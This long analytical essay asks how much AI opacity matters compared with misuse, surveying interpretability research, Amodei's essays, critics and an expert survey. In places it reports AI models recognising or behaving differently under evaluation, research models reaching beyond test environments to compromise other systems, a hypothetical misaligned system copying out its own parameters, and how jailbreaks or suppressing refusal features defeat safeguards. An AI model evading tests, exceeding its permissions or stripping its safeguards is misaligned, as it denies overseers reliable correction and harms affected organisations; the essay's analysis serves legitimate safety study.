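# Opacity or misuse: how much weight to give our ignorance of how language models work

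## What is unknown about language models, and what counts as misuse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers choose a model's mathematical structure, feed it a very large body of text, and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers until the predictions improve. They do not write the rules the model follows. The resulting model can write software and answer expert-level science questions, but nobody, including its developer, can explain in detail how it arrives at a particular answer, a condition researchers call opacity.

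People who study AI risk disagree about how much opacity matters. Some regard it as the central problem, because a developer who cannot explain a system cannot be sure what it will do next. Others think the first concern should be misuse, such as using AI to run scams, break into networks or get help making a biological weapon. The two camps would spend money and political attention differently. Their disagreement is hard to settle partly because the terms are loose. Writers use "opacity" for several kinds of ignorance, "loss of control" has no agreed definition, and "matters as much" can mean at least four things.

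### What developers know

A developer knows how its model was trained and what architecture it has, usually a transformer, in which some layers move information between positions in the text and others process the information at each position. It also has the value of every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), so it can record every multiplication the model performs to produce an answer. But it lacks an explanation of what all that arithmetic is doing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in its blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that a model's learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

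Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "36+59=" with 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how. The individual units inside a model tend to do several unrelated jobs at once, so the researchers built a substitute model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", units that more often correspond to a single idea. They then traced which features influenced which others.

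Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used two calculations side by side to add 36 and 59. One was a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and said it "carried the 1". They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

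The last-digit feature also appeared in unexpected places, such as academic citations, where the model was predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the team replaced that feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. They left for future work the question of how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

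This was one of the successes. The team got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Those figures come from March 2025 and from a model that is now old, so they are a poor guide to what the best current tools can do. They do show that opacity comes in degrees, since researchers can explain parts of some outputs but cannot come close to fully explaining most of them.

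Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The phrase "interpretability failure" can mean either that nobody understands a model or that a tool has produced a wrong explanation, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing faults in automated interpretation, uses the phrase in the second sense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is in effect about the same kind of failure. These autoencoders describe a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text) in ordinary language, and developers check the description by seeing whether the activations can be rebuilt from it. A successful rebuild shows that the description contains enough information to recover the numbers, but not that it correctly explains what they do.

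A wrong explanation is arguably worse than none, since a developer may rely on it when deciding to release a model. Lindsey and colleagues also see a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that mattered for safety, so a search that finds nothing should reassure people only modestly.

### Opacity and secrecy

Developers share the ignorance described above with everyone else. Corporate secrecy is different because the company has information that it withholds and could publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the addition of new companies that year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed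 least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release and with what effect.

A language model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters whose developers published copies from every major stage of training, along with the data mixtures, training code and settings. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another fully open family of models. Anyone can download these files and repeat the training, but nobody can tell just by reading them why a model produces one sentence rather than another. Secrecy does make opacity harder to reduce, because outside researchers cannot study parameters they do not have. Still, the two need different remedies, because a legislature that orders disclosure cannot obtain an explanation that no one has.

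People easily confuse opacity with misuse in public debate. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) has a title that would suit an essay on opacity, but it is about what companies develop internally and in private.

### Müller's three kinds of opacity

In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. He starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all its relevant elements. So a system can be opaque to a customer but clear to an engineer, and it can later become clear to the customer too.

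Müller calls opacity shallow when only the people affected by a decision don't know the reasons for it. For example, a bank tells an applicant that "the system has decided" against a credit card, when the bank could find out why but doesn't say. This is close to secrecy, and Müller regards it as a matter of power. In standard, or "black box", opacity, the experts don't know either. The system has learned useful patterns from its training data, but its programmers cannot say how. Deep opacity is ignorance that no expert could remove.

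Large language models clearly have standard opacity. It is much less clear that they also have deep opacity, because Müller's case for it concerns data and privacy. He argues that nobody can say what a supposedly anonymous dataset might reveal, because that depends on future methods of analysis and on other datasets that someone may combine with it. One could extend this argument to language models, since what a model can do depends partly on tools and prompts that nobody has invented yet. But the extended argument would be about a model's future uses and would not show that the computation behind "95" can't be explained.

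Wood and Rebera (2026) are more pessimistic in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They hold that such systems are opaque both in practice, because they have too many connections for a person to examine and new versions arrive too quickly, and in principle. But they count a system as opaque in principle even when the mathematics behind it is merely not known yet, which is a much weaker standard than Müller's "cannot possibly know". The partial successes of Lindsey and colleagues count against the strongest reading. If opacity were deep throughout, interpretability research would be a waste of money, and the evidence so far does not support that.

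### Who intends the harm

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, adds that the use must go against the developer's intent. That condition excludes cases where a developer or a government builds a system to hurt people, which the simpler definition includes.

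Misalignment occurs when a model acts on aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend, and no person wants the resulting harm. "Aims" here describes a pattern in what the model does and does not imply that it has wishes. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as the system "knowingly" causing harm, though they stretch that word to cover biases a model absorbed in training.

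In an accident, the model causes harm because it lacks information or competence. Nobody intends the harm, and the model is not pursuing anything at odds with its instructions. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. They also warn that their categories overlap. If a misaligned system recruited a malicious person to help copy its parameters out of the company, that would be both misalignment and misuse.

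Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the same paper, sets a higher bar by requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". To accommodate this range, Stix and colleagues grade loss of control from deviations that people can contain fairly easily up to human extinction.

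For a comparison with opacity, whether a definition of loss of control already includes opacity matters more than severity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Opacity then provides much of what the definition requires before anything has happened, so the wording partly settles the argument that opacity is important. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) avoids this by looking only at effects. It counts control as lost if an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised in that situation, the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. By this definition, an agent that only considers a forbidden action, or tries one and is blocked, has not escaped control.

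A workable definition of loss of control is an AI system acting outside what its operators authorised, in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct. The cause could be misalignment, an accident, or a person who deliberately set the system loose.

### How a condition leads to harm

Misuse is an event with a date, a perpetrator and usually a victim, while opacity is a condition that harms nobody by itself. Asking which is worse is a little like asking whether bad street lighting is worse than burglary. The comparison makes sense only once someone has said how opacity contributes to harm.

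Stix and colleagues built a model of loss of control that is also useful here. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, access and permission to do great damage, and a catalyst, such as a malfunction, that triggers that damage. Opacity would be part of the vulnerability, because it makes a catalyst harder to foresee or to notice in time.

Wood and Rebera give the example of a security service that uses an opaque system to pick out possible threats on camera. The system flags an unarmed man, but an officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same system is built into a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval, the same error may kill the man. The operators could hardly have prevented this by restricting where the weapon was used, because they did not know which errors the system was liable to make.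 The system is equally opaque in both cases, but only in the first does a person check its output before anyone is harmed.

Opacity counts as a cause of some harm only if somebody who understood the model better would have acted differently, and so prevented or reduced the harm. It is not enough that the model was opaque, since every large language model is. Testing can sometimes substitute for understanding. For example, a developer can check that a model adds correctly by giving it ten thousand sums, without learning how it adds them. Understanding is useful where testing falls short, as it does on inputs that nobody tried or with a model that behaves differently when tested. It is harder to judge whether opacity caused a harm when someone misused the model, because the user's intention seems at first to be a sufficient explanation, though some people, including Anthropic's chief executive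 Dario Amodei, argue that opacity also raises the risk of misuse.

### Four senses of "matters as much"

Even if opacity contributes to harm, people who say it matters at least as much as misuse may be making quite different claims. Someone can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

The most familiar claim is about expected harm, the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity and added up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) appeal to something like it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* when they want institutions to act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of risks. An estimate for misuse can at least begin with a count of incidents, but opacity has no incidents of its own to count. Its expected harm is the difference between the harm we expect now and the harm we would expect if developers understood their models, and nobody has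 observed a world in which they do.

A claim about a problem's causal role concerns how many other harms the problem helps to cause. A single harm can count in full toward more than one problem. If a criminal gets dangerous help from a model, and the developer would have blocked it had they understood the model better, the harm counts in full toward both misuse and opacity. Showing that opacity contributes to many harms therefore does not show that misuse contributes to fewer.

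It also matters how far extra effort would reduce the problem. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their research plan partly because ordinary safety engineering already works well against them. A modest problem may deserve more additional money than a very large one if the money would help more. Effort can also have side effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user, unless something else stops it. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

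Urgency is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Shah and colleagues favor acting early where the harm would be severe, because waiting to observe it first would be too dangerous. How soon a problem needs attention depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on when the harm would arrive. Suppose misuse were doing damage this year and a filter could be ready in a month, while the worst effects of opacity were ten years away and the science needed to prevent them would take fifteen. Both problems would already be urgent, and even if work on opacity began now, it would finish five years too late.

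## Dario Amodei's essay: opacity as a cause of both misuse and misalignment

Amodei thinks powerful models will arrive some years before the means to understand them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that many of the risks people associate with AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and he included both misuse and misalignment. If he is right, the two camps are partly arguing about a single problem, and money spent on understanding models would also help protect people from criminals.

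Amodei argues that opacity is a cause of both misuse and misalignment and that the problem is urgent, but he does not say that opacity will do more damage than misuse. He also has a commercial stake, since Anthropic sells AI models and, he writes, plans to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

### Why developers cannot rule out misalignment

Amodei starts from the familiar premise that nobody writes the rules a language model follows. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that developers grow these systems more than they build them. A gardener chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but does not decide where each branch goes.

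Amodei lists economies and snowflakes among the many things people understand in principle but not in detail, so opacity alone need not alarm anyone. He worries that training might unintentionally produce a model that tends to deceive people or seek power. A developer who cannot read the model's internal mechanisms cannot reliably predict such a tendency, and so struggles to rule it out. Testing is of limited help because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Amodei compares such testing to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may provide some information, but they would not be reliable.

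The argument shows that developers cannot rule out misalignment, not that it is likely. Amodei more or less accepted this in 2025. He wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic conditions, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical case compelling and with people who found it laughable. He thought opacity helped to explain why they still disagreed, since nobody could look inside a model for signs of deception or power-seeking. A sceptic could fairly reply that this makes the fear hard to disprove. Amodei answers that better tools could supply the missing evidence, though that only helps if researchers would also accept a reassuring result.

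Some of this is now out of date. In a 2026 commentary in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. So models have now done real damage that their developers did not intend, although a system can break out of a test without having a general tendency to seek power.

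Amodei's proposed remedy is a kind of brain scan for models, which he calls an "MRI for AI". A developer would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, correct any it found, and scan again to check whether the correction had worked. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results of the scan. If they kept adjusting the model until the scan came out clean, they might only teach it to produce clean scans, and they would lose their independent check on it.

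### Would understanding a model stop people misusing it?

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by adding filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. Amodei argues that there are far too many possible inputs to check, so the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. A developer can patch the jailbreaks people have found, but doesn't know how many remain. If the developer could see clearly how the model works, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", and could also find out what dangerous knowledge the model contains.

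This is the weakest step in the essay. Amodei concedes one limit in a footnote, saying that his argument applies at least to models that people use through a company's servers. When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and modify them to remove the protections. A thief who stole the parameters could do the same. Knowing exactly how the model works would not help the developer then, because the developer would no longer control it.

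Interpretability might even help someone who has stolen a model. Anthropic's researchers once found the feature inside a Claude model that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, after which the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Someone with a model's parameters could in principle use the same kind of technique to find whatever makes it refuse requests and turn that down.

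Much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask, in the same words, how a pathogen survives in the air. The model performs the same computation for both, so even a perfect scan of it would not reveal what each person plans to do with the answer. The developer could remove the knowledge altogether, but then the vaccine researcher would lose it too. Before anyone can block all jailbreaks, someone has to decide which help to forbid, and even a complete understanding of the network would not settle that question.

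A lot of misuse doesn't involve a jailbreak. A fraudster who wants a polite, well-spelled email to a pensioner can ask for one, and nothing in the request would lead the model to refuse.

Developers can also block dangerous help without understanding the model. Amodei himself described one way to do this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that all models can be jailbroken, so since mid-2025 Anthropic had run a separate classifier that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. In some models it accounted for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests. He reported that the classifiers were highly robust even against sophisticated attacks, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. A classifier of this kind can work even if nobody understands the model behind it, although some newer filters do read a model's activations.

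Better understanding of a model could still prevent harm when the model runs on its developer's servers, the request should be refused no matter who makes it, and the attacker has found wording that gets past the outer filters. Such cases may be rare, but they include help with a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, so they are a serious point in Amodei's favour. They fall well short of showing that opacity causes misuse in general.

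### A race with a timetable

Amodei was hopeful about interpretability research in the essay. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate patterns called features, had given researchers something easier to interpret than individual neurons. Anthropic had used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers could also follow some chains of features. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the feature for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. In an exercise where one team hid a flaw in a model, several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

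But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of them at best. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

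Anthropic set itself the more ambitious target of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It does not appear to have announced that it has reached this target, or explained how it would judge "reliably" and "most". It has reported progress on some other safety goals, announcing in October 2026 that it had built an automated system for attacking its own defences, ahead of a January 2027 target. The public signs of progress on interpretability are encouraging but vaguer. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic had begun using interpretability methods in audits of new models before release, to look for deception and for models that behave differently under evaluation. Anthropic now describes tools that put a model's inner workings into plain language, though these descriptions can pass the developers' checks and still be wrong.

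Other researchers were more pessimistic before these advances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 912 respondents estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% gave it better than even odds. This is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the question was about ordinary users. A developer with special tools might detect a problem without being able to give a customer an honest account of every decision.

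Amodei made three proposals to help interpretability catch up. The most direct was for other AI companies to put more resources into interpretability research and for more academics and independent researchers to join, since much of the work does not require huge amounts of computing power.

Amodei argued that governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making the tests themselves compulsory because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. That was a reasonable position in 2025, when compulsory tests would probably have produced little more than paperwork. Disclosure would at least show which companies were trying, and Amodei hoped it would push them to compete on safety. The weakness of his approach is that a company could comply fully by disclosing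 that it had learned very little about its model and was releasing it anyway.

Amodei also wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. By his own dates, even two years may be too short. If powerful AI is possible in 2027 and the lead lets developers wait until 2029, that is still a year before the earliest date he forecast for mature interpretability. He can reply that partial progress helps, because each advance lets developers catch more problems. But then the case for the policy depends on how useful unfinished tools are, which is harder to establish than the value of a finished one. He also doubted that companies in democracies would slow down at all without compelling evidence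 of danger, given how much money is at stake.

### Two stronger warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think Amodei's remedy is far from adequate. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from much the same observation as his, that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them. They conclude that if anybody builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods and understanding, it will end up with aims that nobody chose, and everyone will die. On this view misuse is a side issue, because it hardly matters whether a terrorist or a well-meaning company builds the system. They do not expect the necessary understanding to arrive in time, and want governments to halt the development of such systems worldwide.

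Amodei answered this kind of pessimism in January 2026, without naming the pair. He accepts that AI could turn on people, but not that it must. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on many ambitious tasks will learn to seek power in general. Amodei says this mistakes a loose story about incentives for a proof. In his experience such stories often turn out to be wrong, and Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text instead of pursuing a single goal. He does find it plausible that some of the many odd behaviours that training produces will be persistent and destructive.

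I think opacity cuts both ways here.

If nobody can predict a model's behaviour from first principles, nobody can be sure whether the result will be catastrophe or safety. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that catastrophe is still more likely, because only a small share of the aims a system might end up with would allow humans to survive. The strength of that reply depends on whether training can produce almost any aim or mostly produces variations on human character. Interpretability research could provide evidence on this, so both sides have a reason to want more of it.

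In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Amodei calling some pessimists "quasi-religious", and agrees with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei's essay does not engage with the pessimists' arguments. He also complains that the essay considers only modest gains in capability, up to the "country of geniuses", and implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops there.

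In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the computer scientist Robert West warned of a slower danger, that people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026), a philosophical essay about the editorial, highlights an imbalance that Horvitz and West describe. AI systems may learn more and more about what moves people, including their fears and their need to belong, while people find the systems harder and harder to understand. A product that a company has tuned to win approval could then gradually wear down its users' scepticism.

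This harm would involve no criminal and perhaps no misaligned model, so it extends the case against opacity beyond Amodei's two risks. But better interpretability may not be the main remedy. Pettersen thinks complete transparency is probably out of reach, and suggests that a system is intelligible enough if people can get answers to practical questions, such as what its designers optimised it for and who is responsible when it causes harm. A company can already answer both questions without understanding any of the model's internal features. To that extent the problem is secrecy, which disclosure laws can help reduce.

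### Is mechanism the wrong thing to look for?

A month after Amodei's first essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that he was backing the wrong kind of research. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the particular neurons and circuits responsible for what a model does. They compare language models to the weather. Meteorologists work with larger patterns rather than following every molecule in the atmosphere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same.

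They also point to the size of advanced models, whose parameters fill files measured in terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

An article in AI Frontiers reviews a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones when researchers switched to another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed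 one task, and the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The example that bears most directly on Amodei's misuse argument is DeepMind's use of sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline method, and DeepMind lowered the priority of the work. This was one technique on one task, and the result is more than a year old, but detecting harmful requests is what Amodei hoped interpretability would make easier.

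The argument about size is less convincing. It shows that nobody can summarize a whole model in a paragraph, but a developer rarely needs that. Whether a model is concealing something in a particular answer is a yes-or-no question, and a doctor can find a broken wrist on an X-ray without a theory of the whole body. The developer does need confidence that the tool gives the right answer in unusual cases too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is reasonable on that point.

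Their alternative also involves looking inside models. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts them, and they report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. They too have an interest, since they describe this as their own work. Their method counts as interpretability in the broad sense used so far. So they disagree with Amodei about the right level of description, and much less about whether developers should try to understand what goes on inside their models.

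Whether people can understand these systems at all is an open question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the conjecture that they can "explanatory optimism". In its strong form, people could understand everything a neural network does. In a weaker form, they could understand most of it, but the rest might involve "alien concepts" that affect the model's behaviour and that no person could grasp. The weak form would satisfy a scientist who wants to know roughly how models work, but it would be less reassuring to someone checking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, which might be in the part people can't understand.

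### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Other critics question whether safe use requires understanding. In a 2019 article on AI in medicine, the philosopher Alex London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still do not fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London thinks this is often wiser than relying on explanations, because many plausible medical theories have turned out to be false, and a treatment with a good explanation can still harm patients. He would judge an AI system by its measured accuracy and restrict it to tasks on which it has been properly tested.

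Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) attacks the concept itself. She argues that nobody has defined "interpretability" precisely, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. They can often achieve those goals more directly. For example, an auditor can check whether a lending system discriminates by comparing its decisions for similar applicants of different races. In her view, treating opacity as the problem makes people overlook solutions that do not involve explaining the algorithm.

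Krishnan's advice works well for much misuse. A developer can filter a model's output to stop it from helping to build weapons, without interpreting the model. The advice works less well for misalignment, where developers want to know how a model will behave in situations they cannot test. They can restrict its permissions and monitor it, which limits the harm from unexpected behavior but doesn't let them predict it.

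London's argument depends on whether we can learn as much from trials of language models as from trials of drugs. One difficulty is that even a large trial can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails no more than about three times in 10,000. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, that still allows 30,000 failures daily. This rate might be acceptable for a drug with mild side effects, but not for a model if a single failure could help somebody start an epidemic.

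The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers deliberately look for inputs unlike those in the tests. A person looking for a jailbreak will try thousands of odd inputs and keep the one that works. Doctors face a similar problem when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and they deal with it by monitoring infections and changing the drugs. Unlike bacteria, though, attackers can read about the tests and plan around them.

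Language models also change much faster than medicines. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule it did fifty years ago, so old trials still apply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within about seven months in 2025. Results from one version are some guide to the next, but nobody can say in detail which behaviours carried over. A developer can rerun its tests on each version, but a trial that took years, as drug trials often do, would be out of date before it finished.

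The comparison with drug trials is weakest when a model behaves differently under test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. In another experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it would treat a test as real use, and its behaviour became more misaligned. Patients in drug trials sometimes behave differently because they know they are in a trial. Researchers control for this with placebos, but no one has an equally dependable control for models. The experiment with the altered model suggests one possibility, and it required only a partial ability to read and change the model's internal state. Partial understanding may be most useful for making tests of models more trustworthy.

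Drug companies have to give regulators their trial data, but Holz notes that results from tests of unreleased AI models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that run them. Nobody else could have discovered or reproduced the incidents he describes. Governments could fix this institutional failure without any advance in interpretability.

So London's approach suits a system that does one stable job, such as reading X-rays, for users who are not trying to break it. It suits a general-purpose model much less well, particularly one that can act on its own. Even for general-purpose models, better trials are available sooner than a full explanation, and neglecting them while waiting for one would be a mistake.

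### How the 2026 essay orders the risks

Amodei returned to the subject on January 26, 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, did not doubt Amodei's sincerity but called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because the remedies Amodei favours match how Anthropic already markets itself.

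In the essay, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared, and he lists five dangers. The first is "autonomy risks", his term for the danger that the AI systems themselves turn against people. The second is misuse by individuals or small groups who want to cause destruction, and the third is misuse by governments or companies that want to seize power. The last two are economic disruption and the indirect effects of very rapid change.

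Amodei does not present this list as a ranking, although misalignment comes first. He says people should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors using AI to seize control than about small groups using it to cause destruction, yet he lists the small groups first. The order mostly follows his thought experiment, in which he asks whether the geniuses are hostile and then, supposing that they obey orders, who might be giving those orders.

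In his 2025 essay, Amodei treated opacity as a cause of both misalignment and misuse. His 2026 essay, published nine months later, separates the two risks. He introduces misuse by asking readers to suppose that the problems of autonomy have been solved and the AI does what people want, in which case a terrorist could still rent it. He lists interpretability as one of four defences against autonomy risks, alongside better training, monitoring, and coordination across the industry and society. Against biological weapons he proposes guardrails and classifiers, government action, and defences such as air purification and faster vaccine development. He still connects interpretability to misuse, mentioning that Anthropic has begun using it to improve its safeguards, but he no longer suggests that it could block every jailbreak.

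Interpretability helps even less against misuse by a government that owns the model. Such a government does not need a jailbreak, and understanding its system better would make its surveillance and propaganda more dependable. Amodei's main defence against this kind of misuse is to keep advanced chips and chip-making tools away from the Chinese Communist Party. He calls this perhaps the most important single action available. He also recommended export controls in 2025, when he stressed that they could give interpretability more time to advance. In 2026 he still wants democracies to use the delay to build AI more carefully, but he writes more about keeping the technology from autocracies.

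## A survey of 272 experts that ranked opacity and misuse side by side

Amodei's essays give the view of one executive with a company to run. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider range of opinion in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 people who work on AI risk to rate 24 dangers over the five years to September 2030. The list had one entry for opacity and three for misuse.

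The panel put AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top on every measure, and left opacity out of the top five for both severity and concern. This supports worrying about misuse first, but less strongly than it seems to, because many of opacity's effects appear elsewhere on the same list.

### How the panel worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers without names attached. In September 2025 the panellists gave ratings and could explain their reasons. In October they saw the spread of ratings, read one another's comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November. Repeating the questions should reduce disagreement caused only by misread definitions, but not real disagreement. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

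To rate severity, each panellist split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who expected moderate damage but feared worse might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". Panellists did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately left those efforts vague, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

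"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would count, but so would a wave of cybercrime that cost just over $100 billion and killed nobody. A 20% chance of catastrophe by this definition is therefore much less alarming than a 20% chance of a million deaths.

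Panellists rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise. Eighty-four people rated weapons and cyberattacks, and 163 rated opacity, the most for any risk. The two severity scores therefore come from different sets of people.

### What worried the panel most

Three risks tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics (a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems). Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, gaps so small that the order means little.

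Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, which on this scale means up to 99 deaths, scores 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, though its expected harm is far greater.

The estimated chance of catastrophe is more useful. Assuming nobody makes any extra effort, the panel's average was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, and only 12.8% for false information. The interval shows roughly how much the average might change with another group of similar experts, but it doesn't measure how wrong all of them might be.

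"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both this category and the weapons category. So the high score for dangerous capabilities is only partly a score for misuse.

In a separate question, panellists saw the whole list and picked up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, then large-scale disinformation and surveillance, another form of misuse, at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

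### Where opacity came

The list calls opacity "lack of transparency or interpretability". The paper gives opacity's exact scores only in charts and an open dataset, but figures in the text set upper limits. Its mean severity was at most 3.44, the score of the fifth-ranked risk. At most 21.6% of the panel, or 59 people, named it among their top three concerns. Since 163 claimed expertise in it, at least 104 people who said they knew the subject did not choose it, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge about it.

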